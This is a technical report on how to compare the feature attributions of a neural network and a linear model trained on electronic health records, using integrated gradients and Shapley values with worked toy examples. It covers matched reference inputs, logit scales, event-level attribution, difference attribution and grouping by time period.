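# Comparing the feature attributions of a neural network and a linear model to test whether they rely on the same inputs

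## The question and the two models being compared

Feature attribution techniques divide a model's prediction into contributions from each input. Researchers use them mostly on neural networks, because it is hard to learn much about a network by directly inspecting its thousands or millions of weights. A more specialised use is to test whether a neural network and a much simpler linear model trained on the same data rely on the same inputs.

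The question tends to come up when the network's accuracy is disappointing. In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) trained models on the primary-care records of 570,125 people in the UK aged 65 or over. The models predicted who would have an emergency hospital admission within twelve months. One was a network designed to use the order and spacing of medical events, and another was a logistic regression. They scored both by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who was admitted above a random patient who was not (0.5 is random guessing, 1 is perfect). Using medical events alone, the regression scored 0.688 and the network 0.685. With age, sex and deprivation added, the network scored higher than the regression in cross-validation (0.712 against 0.705) but lower on 63,347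 new patients (0.702 against 0.733).

Aslam and colleagues started from the common hypothesis that order and timing carry information a regression cannot fully use. They explain the result by saying that an older person's risk depends mainly on which conditions and drugs they have, and much less on the sequence. That may well be right, but similar scores could arise in two different ways. The network may have learned roughly the same weighted list of diagnoses as the regression, with more computation. Or it may use information in the timing that the regression lacks, but miss something the regression captures, so that the gains and losses cancel.

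Developers want to know which, because it is hard to justify paying for a network that has only learned the same relationships as the regression, whereas one that relies on different evidence might be worth combining with the regression. Sometimes their question is about time periods. In *How Deep is the Signal?*, Raviez, Wang and Delaney (2026) varied how many years of history a network received when predicting colorectal cancer. Its AUC rose from 0.551 with two years to 0.590 with eighteen, and XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, peaked at 0.589. Models with such similar peak AUCs may still rely on different years of history.

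Clinicians have a different reason to ask which inputs a model relies on, which is to judge whether its prediction rests on credible facts. To help them do this, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, highlighted the record entries behind a network's prediction. For one woman with metastatic breast cancer, the network predicted a 19.9% risk of dying in hospital, and the highlighted entries included notes about fluid and infection around her lungs. A 28-factor logistic model predicted a 9.3% risk, with blood tests and pulse as the top predictors. This difference is weak evidence about what the two kinds of model tend to learn, because the logistic model never received the notes.

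Auditors worry about where a model's accuracy comes from. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues that a model can gain real accuracy from judgments that clinicians have already made and left in the record. This gain is a shortcut if the vendor claims that the model detects illness before clinicians do. Laboratory tests are an obvious way for these judgments to reach the model. In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) point out that a test order alone often reveals where the patient was and how sick they seemed.

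Finally, scientists use models to learn about the data. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) treats attributions as a tool for planning studies. An input that matters to the network but not to the linear model is worth investigating, because it may be a sign of an interaction or a time pattern that nobody thought to include.

### A health record and two ways to read it

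In this report, a health record is a list of dated codes, each a standard label for a diagnosis, drug, procedure or other event. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) represents a record as a set of pairs $(c, t)$, where $c$ is a code and $t$ is its time, and keeps only pairs from before the prediction date. For example, a patient with a prediction date of 1 January 2017 might have heart failure in May 2011, a metformin prescription in November 2016 and an emergency visit on 20 December 2016. Real datasets contain many distinct codes. *Deep Contextual Clinical Prediction with Reverse Distillation* (Kodialam, Boiarsky and colleagues, 2020) uses the insurance records of 121,593 people, which contain 37,004 distinct codes, and each patient has only a small fraction of them.

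The linear baseline is the simpler comparison model, whose score is a weighted sum of its features. In the usual case, logistic regression, that score is a logit, the log-odds of the predicted probability $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $w_j$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, and lower probabilities have negative logits.

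A weighted sum needs a fixed set of features, so the dated list must be converted into columns. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest method, one yes-or-no feature for each kind of event in the first 24 hours of a hospital stay. This discards all timing within the day. Kodialam and colleagues keep some timing with a windowed linear model, in which each feature indicates whether a given code occurred within a given window before the prediction date. They tried windows reaching back 15, 30, 60, 90, 180, 360, 540 and 720 days, plus one covering the whole history, and kept the best five. Five windows and 37,004 codes make about 185,000 features, but a penalty on the weights drives most of the weights to zero. In their model of death risk, 106 features had nonzero weights.

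All these windows end on the prediction date, so they nest, and the weights for a single code add up as it becomes more recent. Suppose an emergency visit has a weight of 0.3 in the 30-day window, 0.2 in the 360-day window and 0.1 in the unlimited one. A visit twelve days ago then adds 0.6 to the logit, one six months ago adds 0.3, and one three years ago 0.1. The model can therefore treat recent and old events differently. What it cannot do is give a combination of codes any effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. Nor does it register how often a code occurred within a window. (Gao and colleagues use counts in place of yes-or-no features, and two windows that do not overlap: the last year and everything earlier.)

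A network receives the same record as a sequence. Burkhart and colleagues represent a hospital stay as a chronological series of entries, such as an order for an albumin test or a transfer out of the emergency department, and train the network to predict each entry from those before it. Du and colleagues add to each entry the number of days since the patient's first event.

The network of Kodialam and colleagues represents each code as a vector, a list of 300 numbers learned during training. For each visit, it adds up the vectors of all the codes, plus a vector that encodes how long before the prediction date the visit took place. It then applies self-attention, which recomputes each visit's vector as a weighted average over all the patient's visits, with weights that depend on what those visits contain. A last stage converts the results into a probability. Self-attention allows a skin ulcer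 to affect the prediction more in a patient with years of heart disease than in one without, even if nobody specified that combination in advance.

The neural network is more flexible than the linear model, but it has less information in some respects. It takes in only the 512 most recent visits and treats every gap longer than a year as exactly one year. It therefore cannot distinguish a diagnosis made two years ago from one made five years ago by date, whereas a linear model with a 720-day window can distinguish diagnoses made within the last 720 days from older ones.

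### What an attribution measures

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the standard definition. For a model $F$, an input $x$ with $n$ components, and a neutral reference input $x'$, an attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$, relative to $x'$. The definition includes a reference input because crediting a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For images, the usual reference is a black picture. For health records, a natural choice is an empty record, and Du and colleagues use its numerical counterpart, a vector of zeros.

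For the linear baseline the calculation is immediate. On the logit scale, feature $j$ contributes

$$a_j = w_j\,(x_j - x'_j)$$

and the contributions sum exactly to the difference between the patient's logit and the logit of the reference input. With an empty record as reference, every feature that is present gets its own weight and every absent one gets zero. The scale matters here. A weight of 1 always adds 1 to the logit, but it moves a patient from 5% to about 13%, or from 50% to 73%, depending on the rest of the record.

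A network has no single weight per input, so its attributions require a separate method, commonly integrated gradients or Shapley values. Integrated gradients averages the network's sensitivity to an input along a path from the reference input to the actual one. Shapley values average the effect of adding an input over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

### Same inputs, same function, same reasoning

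People who say that a network "does the same thing" as a regression may mean one of three things. *Same inputs* means that the outputs of both models depend on the same parts of the record, to about the same degree. *Same function* means that both models return the same output for every possible record. *Same reasoning* means that they reach that output through the same internal steps. If two models compute the same function, they must depend on the same inputs, but the reverse is not true.

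In a toy example with two codes, heart failure ($H$) and kidney disease ($K$), each code is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The linear model's logit is $-3 + H + K$, and the network's is $-3 + 2HK$.

| Codes in the record | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Heart failure only | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| Kidney disease only | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| Both | 26.9% | 26.9% |

Both models depend only on these two codes. For a patient who has both, each model's logit is 2 higher than for an empty record. The codes play interchangeable roles, so each gets the same attribution, 1, in both models. But for a patient with heart failure alone, the linear model predicts more than twice the risk that the neural network does. If the two conditions nearly always occur together in the test data, hardly any patient will show this difference, and the AUCs will also be close.

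Real models diverge in the same way. Kodialam and colleagues warn that a deep model and a linear model can make the same classifications without having learned the same boundary. Across all their test patients, the AUCs for predicting death were similar, at 0.856 for the network and 0.834 for the windowed linear model. But for one woman aged 90 or over, with more than 700 recorded visits, the network estimated a 71.1% chance of death and the linear model 5.4%, a gap of almost 3.8 on the logit scale. She died during the prediction period. The alarm thresholds that gave the two models the same false positive rate were nearly identical (0.34 and 0.33), so a difference in scale does not explain the gap. The case is more telling because the network was first trained to imitate the same linear model. However, they chose her as an illustration, and one patient cannot show how common such gaps are.

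Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, also give evidence that equal accuracy does not guarantee the same function, even between two training runs of the same network. On simulated data with 5,000 training cases, all their logistic regressions and neural networks had an average accuracy between 74.0% and 74.1%. Across their experiments, however, the risk that a network assigned to a given individual varied far more from one training run to the next than a regression's did.

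Matching attributions should also be interpreted cautiously. *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy risk* found that the same six predictors ranked highest in a logistic regression and two tree-based models. The paper correctly calls this agreement descriptive and adds that it does not exclude non-linear effects. The agreement is evidence that the models rely on the same inputs, but they could still compute different functions of those inputs.

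This kind of test cannot show whether two models use the same reasoning. Sundararajan and colleagues require any attribution method to give equal attributions to two networks that have equal outputs on all inputs, however differently they are built. Integrated gradients meets that requirement, so it cannot reveal differences in the internal steps of two models that compute the same function. For example, Kodialam and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their network, with unlimited width and unclipped dates, can reproduce a windowed linear model exactly. The linear model receives "within the last 30 days" as an input feature, whereas the network builds it from sine and cosine waves and passes it through self-attention. Evidence about reasoning has to come from inside the network, for instance from correlating its internal units with the linear model's features, which Kodialam and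 colleagues also did.

### The steps of the test

Many comparisons stop after finding that two lists of important features look similar. In *Predicting Future Organ Support Needs Using Longitudinal Emergency Department Data*, Chiacchia, Lebold and colleagues (2026) built three models from 32,329 emergency admissions and report that similar features mattered in all of them. But they measured importance by coefficient size in the regression, improvement in fit in the tree model and Shapley values in the network, so each list ranks features by a different quantity. A more careful test has four steps.

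1. For the same patients, compute each input's contribution to the logit of both models, against the same reference input.
2. Add up the contributions within groups, such as time periods or families of related codes, to get one list of totals per model, its attribution profile.
3. Compare the two profiles, and judge any gap between them against the gap between repeated training runs of the same model.
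4. Remove or alter the inputs in question and check whether each model's output or accuracy changes as its profile implies.

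## Computing attributions for both models on the same footing

A network's gradients and attention weights are poor substitutes for a linear model's weights, though researchers have tried both when comparing a network with a linear baseline.

Even the weights are awkward to compare. A weight depends on the units of its feature. The weight for body temperature in Fahrenheit is five-ninths of the weight in Celsius, although the predictions are identical. A weight also describes the whole model rather than a particular patient, so a code may have a large weight and still contribute nothing for the many patients who never had it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that multiplying each weight by the patient's feature value solves the second problem, but implicitly assumes that zero is the right value to compare against.

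A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes when one input changes slightly. In a linear model it equals the input's weight everywhere, but in a network it varies with the input values and can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is higher than at $x = 0$. Gradients can also overstate an effect. The toy network of the previous section had the logit $-3 + 2HK$, where $H$ is heart failure and $K$ is kidney disease. For a patient with both codes, each gradient is 2. Multiplying gradients by feature values therefore gives the two codes a total of 4, although together they raise the logit by only 2.

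Attention weights are even less comparable to coefficients. They are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a code that raises the risk from one that lowers it. They also cover only one route through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues note that in a recurrent network with attention, a word can also influence the output through the network's memory. Du and colleagues similarly object that an earlier health-record model's attention scores did not connect features to patient outcomes. It is therefore hard to conclude anything from a large attention weight on a code with a small regression coefficient.

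### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid these problems by averaging the gradient over a whole path. For a model $F$, an input $x$ and a reference input $x'$, the attribution of input $i$ is

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0, at the reference input, to 1, at the actual input. When the reference is an empty record, the method raises all the patient's codes together from 0 to 1 and averages the gradient along the way. In the toy network, both codes have the value $\alpha$ at each stage, so the gradient for heart failure is $2\alpha$, and its average between 0 and 1 is 1. Each code gets an attribution of 1, and the total of 2 equals the rise in the logit.

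The totals always work out in this way, a property known as completeness:

$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the model's gradient along a path gives the total change in its output. The model must therefore have usable gradients along the path, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this assumption. Neural networks and logistic regression meet this condition, but models made of decision trees do not.

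Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference in outputs, and using more steps if they don't. This check is worth doing for every patient because a numerical error in the network's attributions could be mistaken for a difference between the models.

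Health records pose a problem for this method because a patient either has a code or does not, while the path runs through records in which codes are only partly present. Suppose a second network has the logit $-3 + 2HK^2$. It gives every possible patient the same risk as the first, since squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. But for a patient with both codes, its integrated gradients are 2/3 for heart failure and 4/3 for kidney disease, where the first network's were 1 and 1. The attributions differ only because the two functions differ at fractional values, which no patient has. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) raise a related objection for language models that read financial text. They argue that words are not continuous quantities and that converting them into vectors may not preserve the relationships between them, so they use Shapley values instead.

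### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team. Here the inputs are the team. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and all the others have their reference values. With $N$ as the set of all $n$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

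The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The formula is therefore equivalent to starting from the reference input, switching the inputs to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output changes when $i$ is switched, and averaging that change over all orders. In the toy network, switching the first code changes nothing and switching the second adds 2, whichever order they come in. Each code comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 1. Shapley values also satisfy completeness, because the changes along any one order add up to the full difference.

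This procedure uses only whole codes, so the two toy networks that agree on every patient also get the same Shapley values. The drawback is the amount of computation. The number of subsets doubles with each extra input, so for records of realistic length, software has to sample orders at random, and each order takes as many runs of the network as there are inputs. For a record with 500 entries, 100 sampled orders would need about 50,000 runs, compared with perhaps 50 to 300 gradient calculations for integrated gradients. Du and colleagues chose integrated gradients because the number of steps does not grow with the length of the record. Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that switching inputs one at a time produces combinations unlike anything in the network's training data.

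Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, with zeros as reference. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, which limits the output, while Shapley values give each input half. They regard the choice as partly subjective. The disagreement is often smaller. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $x_1 = 5$, $x_2 = 1$, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) reports integrated gradients of 180 and 36 and Shapley values of 170 and 46. The paper also shows that the Shapley calculation converges to integrated gradients if one cuts each input's change into many tiny steps and averages over random orders of all the steps.

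Some software labelled SHAP doesn't calculate exact Shapley values. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, works through the network layer by layer, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that its answer can depend on how the network is arranged. For the product of three inputs, all equal to 1, the correct Shapley values are 1/3 each. DeepSHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies the last two first. In a comparison with a linear baseline, whose attributions are exact, any approximation error is in the network's attributions and will look like a difference in what the network learned.

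Another version fills in missing inputs with values that typically accompany the ones present, so it assigns nonzero attributions to inputs that the model doesn't use but that correlate with inputs it does. Sundararajan and Najmi applied it to a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and the other seven also received nonzero attributions. This version also lacks the linearity property that allows attributions of two models to be subtracted, so it is a poor choice for this test. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses Shapley values report the version, the reference data, and the estimation method.

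### Why one method can serve both models

For a linear model, integrated gradients and Shapley values both reduce to the formula from the previous section, $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$. The gradient of the logit with respect to $x_j$ is $w_j$ at every point on the path, so the average in integrated gradients is also $w_j$. For Shapley values, switching $x_j$ from its reference value to its actual value changes the logit by $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$ no matter which other inputs have already changed.

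Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a more general result about attribution methods that satisfy completeness, give zero to inputs the model does not use, and are linear, meaning that the attributions of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their attributions. On a linear model, every such method gives weight times (input minus reference). On a smooth nonlinear model, it gives the gradient times (input minus reference) plus a remainder. They also show that if the method gives similar attributions to similar models, the model's curvature limits the size of this remainder.

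An analyst can therefore apply one method to both models and still get the linear baseline's usual contributions. Running the network's attribution code on the linear baseline also tests the software. If the result differs from $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, the code or the reference input is wrong. Since the choice of method changes only the network's attributions, it helps to compute them with both integrated gradients and Shapley values. If a gap between the models appears with integrated gradients and disappears with Shapley values, it probably comes from how the methods divide credit for combinations of inputs, and is weak evidence that the network relies on different inputs from the linear model.

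### Matching the scale, the reference input and the cases

The two calculations need the same settings as well as the same formula. The output scale is the easiest setting to get wrong, because most people think about risk in probabilities. But the simple closed form for a logistic regression's Shapley values holds only on the logit scale, as *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out. On the probability scale, heart failure in the toy linear model contributes about 7 percentage points for a patient with heart failure alone and about 11 for one who also has kidney disease. Someone comparing probabilities might mistakenly conclude that the model had learned an interaction between the two diseases. The ranking of features can also change between scales, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows by plotting one model's attributions on both.

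Using the logit for both models does not make their attributions fully comparable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explains a linear model and a small neural network on the logit scale, with the closed form for the linear model and 50-step integrated gradients for the network, but still warns that the two scales are not directly comparable. Overconfidence can cause this. If a network's logits are all twice as far from zero as the data justify, its attributions will also be twice as large, even if it uses the inputs in the same proportions as the linear baseline. The analyst can first recalibrate the network by dividing its logit by a constant, which divides every attribution by the same constant and leaves their proportions unchanged.

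The reference input needs more thought, because changing it can change the attributions even when the model stays the same. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, describe attributions as answers to a contrastive question: why did the model give this output for this input, rather than its output for the reference? Their example is a model that recommends hiring a furniture mover only if the applicant is male and good at lifting. In their population of applicants, 90% are male and half are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, with that population as reference, being male gets 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45. If the reference gives equal weight to every combination of the two features, each gets 0.375. The model treats the two features symmetrically, but being male gets less in the first case because it does little to distinguish this applicant from the others.

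The attributions of common diagnoses also depend on the reference. Suppose 60% of patients have a code for hypertension and its weight in the linear baseline is 0.4. With an empty record as reference, the code contributes 0.4 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. With the average patient as reference, it contributes 0.16 for those who have it and −0.24 for those who do not. Either reference is valid, but comparing the two models' attributions requires using the same one for both.

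Even "all zeros" can mean different things, depending on how the features are encoded. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which sex is one of the features. A man's sex gets an attribution of 0 if 0 stands for male, but −10 if 0 stands for female, although the model and the man are the same. Age causes a similar problem in health records, because an age of zero describes a newborn. With a weight of 0.05 per year, an 80-year-old would get 4 logits from age alone. One solution is to give the reference record the patient's own age and sex, following a suggestion by Sundararajan and Najmi about features that a person cannot change. These features then get zero attribution in both models, and the attributions explain only the medical history. However, they can no longer show whether the two models rely equally on age.

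The network poses a further difficulty because its reference is often a set of zero vectors rather than a record. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that this is not a valid input for a text network, but they think it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. For the linear baseline, an empty record is a valid input, with a logit equal to the constant $b$. It is therefore important to check both models' outputs at the reference. Suppose both give a patient a 40% risk, but at the reference the linear baseline gives 2% and the network 30%. The linear attributions will then add up to about 3.5 and the network's to about 0.4. The network will seem to make little use of the record, but the totals differ because the models have different outputs at the reference.

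Averaging attributions over many real reference patients avoids the artificial zero vector, and Chen and colleagues prefer this to any single reference. For the linear model, the result is the same as using one reference patient with average features, but for a network it generally is not. The analyst should therefore compute the attributions against each reference patient and then average them, using the same reference patients for both models.

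Experiments have not settled which reference is best. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) tested six kinds on five tabular data sets, using four attribution methods. It measured how far the model's accuracy fell when the inputs with the highest attributions were replaced with noise. All four methods were very sensitive to the reference, and no reference was best throughout. Zeros and averages of the training data generally did well, whereas the most distant record in the data often did no better than a random choice. It is probably sensible to repeat the comparison with an empty record and with real patients as references, and to distrust any difference between the models that appears with only one of them.

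Finally, both sets of attributions must cover the same patients, because a sample with more heart disease will produce a larger total attribution for heart disease even if the model is unchanged.

### From vectors and windows to medical events

The two models receive the record in different forms, so their attributions need a common unit. The natural unit is a medical event, which is a code and its date.

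The network represents each event as a vector, often of several hundred numbers, and integrated gradients give an attribution to each number separately. These are meaningless individually. Nobody can say what the 47th component of the vector for metformin stands for. But completeness holds across all of them, so adding up the attributions within a vector gives the event's share of the change in the logit. For an event $e$ with vector components $z_{e,1}, \dots, z_{e,d}$, the attribution is

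$$a_e = \sum_{k=1}^{d} (z_{e,k} - z'_{e,k}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_{e,k}}\,d\alpha$$

where the gradient is again taken along the path from the reference to the actual input. The sum must keep the signs, since adding absolute values would break completeness. Du and colleagues use this sum. In their model, the vector for a laboratory test is the sum of one vector for the test and another for the range of its result, and they compute a single attribution for the combination. If the linear baseline has separate features for "albumin tested" and "albumin low", their contributions should be added together before the comparison.

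Some networks add a vector for the date to the vectors for the codes. If the reference sets the date vector to zero too, the dates themselves get part of the credit, and the linear baseline has no matching item because its features already include timing. It is simpler to keep the dates fixed and scale only the code vectors up from zero. Any information in the number and spacing of visits then becomes part of the reference output and gets no credit.

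Networks also tend to limit the length of the input record. Du and colleagues keep at most 512 entries or five years of history, and drop the earliest entries when a record is too long. A diagnosis from eight years ago therefore gets an attribution of exactly zero from such a network, while a linear baseline with an all-history window may give it some weight. Because this difference comes from the models' inputs rather than from what they learned, a fair comparison needs a linear baseline trained on the same shortened records.

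The linear baseline's features are time windows rather than events. To get an attribution for each event, the analyst adds up the weights of all the windows that contain it, as in the previous section. For example, a code might have weights of 0.5 for the last 30 days, 0.3 for the last 365 days and 0.1 for all history. An occurrence of that code contributes 0.9 if it is 10 days old, 0.4 if it is 200 days old and 0.1 if it is five years old.

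Reporting the weights window by window without this conversion would be misleading, because the 0.1 for all history would look like an attribution to the distant past, even for a patient whose only event was last week.

Now suppose the code occurs twice, 10 days ago and 200 days ago. Separately, the two events would contribute 0.9 and 0.4, but together they contribute only 0.9, because the recent event already switches on all three features. So even the linear baseline is not additive over events, although it is additive over its features. Shapley values can divide the 0.9 between the two events if the events are treated as the inputs. The recent event adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, an average of 0.7. The older one adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 0.2.

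A shortcut for models of this kind is to divide each window's weight equally among the code's occurrences inside that window. In the example, the recent event gets all of the 0.5 and half of the 0.3 and the 0.1, which makes 0.7. If a monthly prescription occurs twelve times in the past year, including once in the past 30 days, the latest gets about 0.53 and each of the others about 0.03. A network may respond to every repeat, and could give far more attribution to the older prescriptions. That would be a real difference between the models, but it might only reflect that yes-or-no features do not record how many times a code occurs. If the linear baseline used counts in windows that do not overlap, each event would add the weight of its window, and this problem would not arise.

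One could also argue for giving the whole 0.9 to the most recent event, since the linear baseline's output depends only on that event. This would move the baseline's attributions towards the present, and they would no longer follow the rule applied to the network. The strictest solution is to treat events as the inputs for both models. The analyst deletes events from the raw record, rebuilds each model's features, and calculates Shapley values from the outputs. This takes a lot of computation for the network, but less if the analyst deletes events in groups.

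### Attributing the difference between two models

With these settings matched, there is a more direct way to find out where two models part company. Call the network's logit $f$ and the linear baseline's $g$. The difference $f - g$ is itself a function of the record, so it has attributions of its own. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed reference are both linear, and therefore

$$a_i(f - g) = a_i(f) - a_i(g)$$

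Subtracting the two lists of attributions is the same as explaining the disagreement itself. By completeness, the differences add up to

$$\sum_i \big(a_i(f) - a_i(g)\big) = \big(f(x) - g(x)\big) - \big(f(x') - g(x')\big)$$

Subtracting one model's attributions from the other's would be useful for cases like Kodialam and colleagues' patient aged 90 or over, whose two predictions were almost 3.8 apart on the logit scale. The subtraction would divide that gap, minus any gap at the reference, among the entries in her record.

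The method can also miss a real difference in behaviour. In the toy example, all the attribution differences are zero for a patient with both codes, although the models disagree about a patient with heart failure alone. Each subtraction describes the disagreement about only one patient, so the comparison has to include patients on whom the models disagree.

Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Based Cloud Cover Parameterization for ICON*, applied this idea to two neural networks that estimate cloud cover for ICON, a climate model. They had trained one on simulations of the whole globe and the other on simulations of the tropical Atlantic and parts of the neighbouring continents. In the Atlantic region, the global network predicted too much cloud at a height of about 7 km. The regional network was accurate there, so they could use its predictions as a reference to find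 which inputs raised the global network's predictions above them.

SHAP values for both networks were calculated on the same random samples of about 10,000 regional cases, repeated with ten random seeds. The global network's average error at that height was 0.95 percentage points of cloud cover, and the summed attributions recovered 0.81 of this. Humidity and cloud ice accounted for the excess, while pressure and temperature partly offset it. The shortfall is not surprising, because the calculation left out inputs that only one network had, and SHAP values for deep networks are approximate.

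Grundner and colleagues drew each network's reference cases from its own training data, choosing them so that the two networks' average outputs were equal. This makes the total attributions comparable, because the reference terms cancel in the sum, but it doesn't make the attributions to individual inputs comparable. For example, suppose two identical linear models have two features, each with a weight of 1. One has reference averages of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other 0.8 and 0.2, so the average output is 1 in both. For a case where both features equal 1, the first model's attributions are 0.8 and 0.2, and the second's are 0.2 and 0.8. The attributions differ by 0.6 and −0.6 even though the models are identical. Some of the credit that Grundner and colleagues give to humidity and ice could also come from differences in the reference cases. Using the same reference cases for both networks would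 have removed this doubt, and the remaining gap between their average outputs would have been a single known constant.

Suppose that changing an input from its reference value to its actual value raises $f$ by at least as much as it raises $g$, whatever the values of the other inputs. Chen and Guo prove that the input's Shapley value is then at least as large in $f$ as in $g$, because a Shapley value is an average of exactly these changes, with the same weights for both models. They illustrate this with sentences about stable earnings at Amazon and at Coca-Cola, treating a sentiment model as a separate function for each company. The word "earnings" gets an attribution of 0.36 for Amazon and 0.61 for Coca-Cola.

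The converse of the theorem is false. An input can have a larger attribution in the network without having a larger effect there for every patient, and it can have equal attributions in the two models without having equal effects, as the toy models illustrate.

Chen and Guo also show that there is no such guarantee for different inputs in different models. An analyst can ask whether heart failure counts for more in the network than in the linear baseline, but it is much less meaningful to ask whether heart failure in the network counts for more than kidney disease in the linear baseline. The attribution for heart failure includes the effect of adding it to a record that already contains kidney disease, while the attribution for kidney disease includes the effect of adding it to a record that already contains heart failure. Because these effects start from different records, a model in which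 heart failure has the larger effect on an empty record need not give it the larger attribution.

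## Adding attributions up over time periods and codes

Health records are usually too sparse for an analyst to compare the two models' attributions one medical event at a time. In *A deep learning model to dynamically predict cancer-associated thromboembolism*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a network on cancer patients' records with 1,934 possible kinds of entry. The average record held 157 entries before treatment began, so it lacked more than 90% of the possible kinds. Many codes also occur in only a few patients, which makes their average attributions noisy.

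Looking at inputs one at a time can also make a group of related inputs seem unimportant. Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, studied a tree-based model that predicted which of 1,534 stroke patients would leave hospital with a disability. Ten of its 1,714 features were scores for everyday activities, and the credit for these abilities was split among them. When their attributions were added together, the ten became the second most important input, about level with the main score for stroke severity. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, explain more generally that Shapley values spread the joint contribution of strongly correlated features across all of them, leaving many small numbers.

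Developers usually compare attributions to answer questions about groups of inputs, such as whether the network uses older history than the linear baseline does, or whether it relies more on drugs than on diagnoses.

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by their practical meaning or by how strongly they correlate. They see no gold standard for grouping and recommend trying several groupings on the same predictions. For health records, the natural groups are periods before the prediction date, families of codes, or combinations of the two, such as "heart drugs in the last year". Each event must belong to exactly one group so that, for both models, the group totals still add up to the difference between the patient's logit and the reference input's logit. Periods should therefore not overlap, even if the linear baseline's own windows do.

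He and colleagues merged diagnosis codes into 1,862 broader categories before training, so their network cannot distinguish codes within a category. If a linear baseline uses the original codes, the analyst has to sum its attributions within each category before comparing the two models.

### Signed and absolute totals

Let $a_{p,e}$ be the attribution of event $e$ in the record of patient $p$, and let $E_p(G)$ be that patient's events in group $G$. With $N$ patients, there are at least three reasonable totals:

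$$A_G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \sum_{e \in E_p(G)} a_{p,e} \qquad B_G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \sum_{e \in E_p(G)} |a_{p,e}| \qquad C_G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \Big|\sum_{e \in E_p(G)} a_{p,e}\Big|$$

The signed total $A_G$ is the average net effect of the group on the logit. The absolute total $B_G$ adds up the sizes of the effects, whether they raise or lower the logit. In the third total, $C_G$, events can cancel within a patient but not between patients. $C_G$ always lies between $|A_G|$ and $B_G$.

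The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a patient has two recent events with attributions of +1.0 and −0.8, and two older ones with +0.3 and +0.2.

| Rule | Recent events | Older events |
|---|---|---|
| Signed total | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Absolute total | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Signed mean per event | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Absolute mean per event | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Share of the absolute total | 78% | 22% |

The older period's signed total is more than twice the recent period's, but its absolute total is less than a third as large. Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. The older events did more to raise this patient's risk above the reference, while removing either recent event would change the prediction more.

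Suppose the linear baseline gives the same patient's recent events +0.4 and −0.2, and gives the older events the same attributions as the network does. Its signed totals are then 0.2 for the recent period and 0.5 for the older one, the same as the network's. But the absolute total for the recent period is 0.6 for the baseline and 1.8 for the network, so the network responds three times as strongly to those events.

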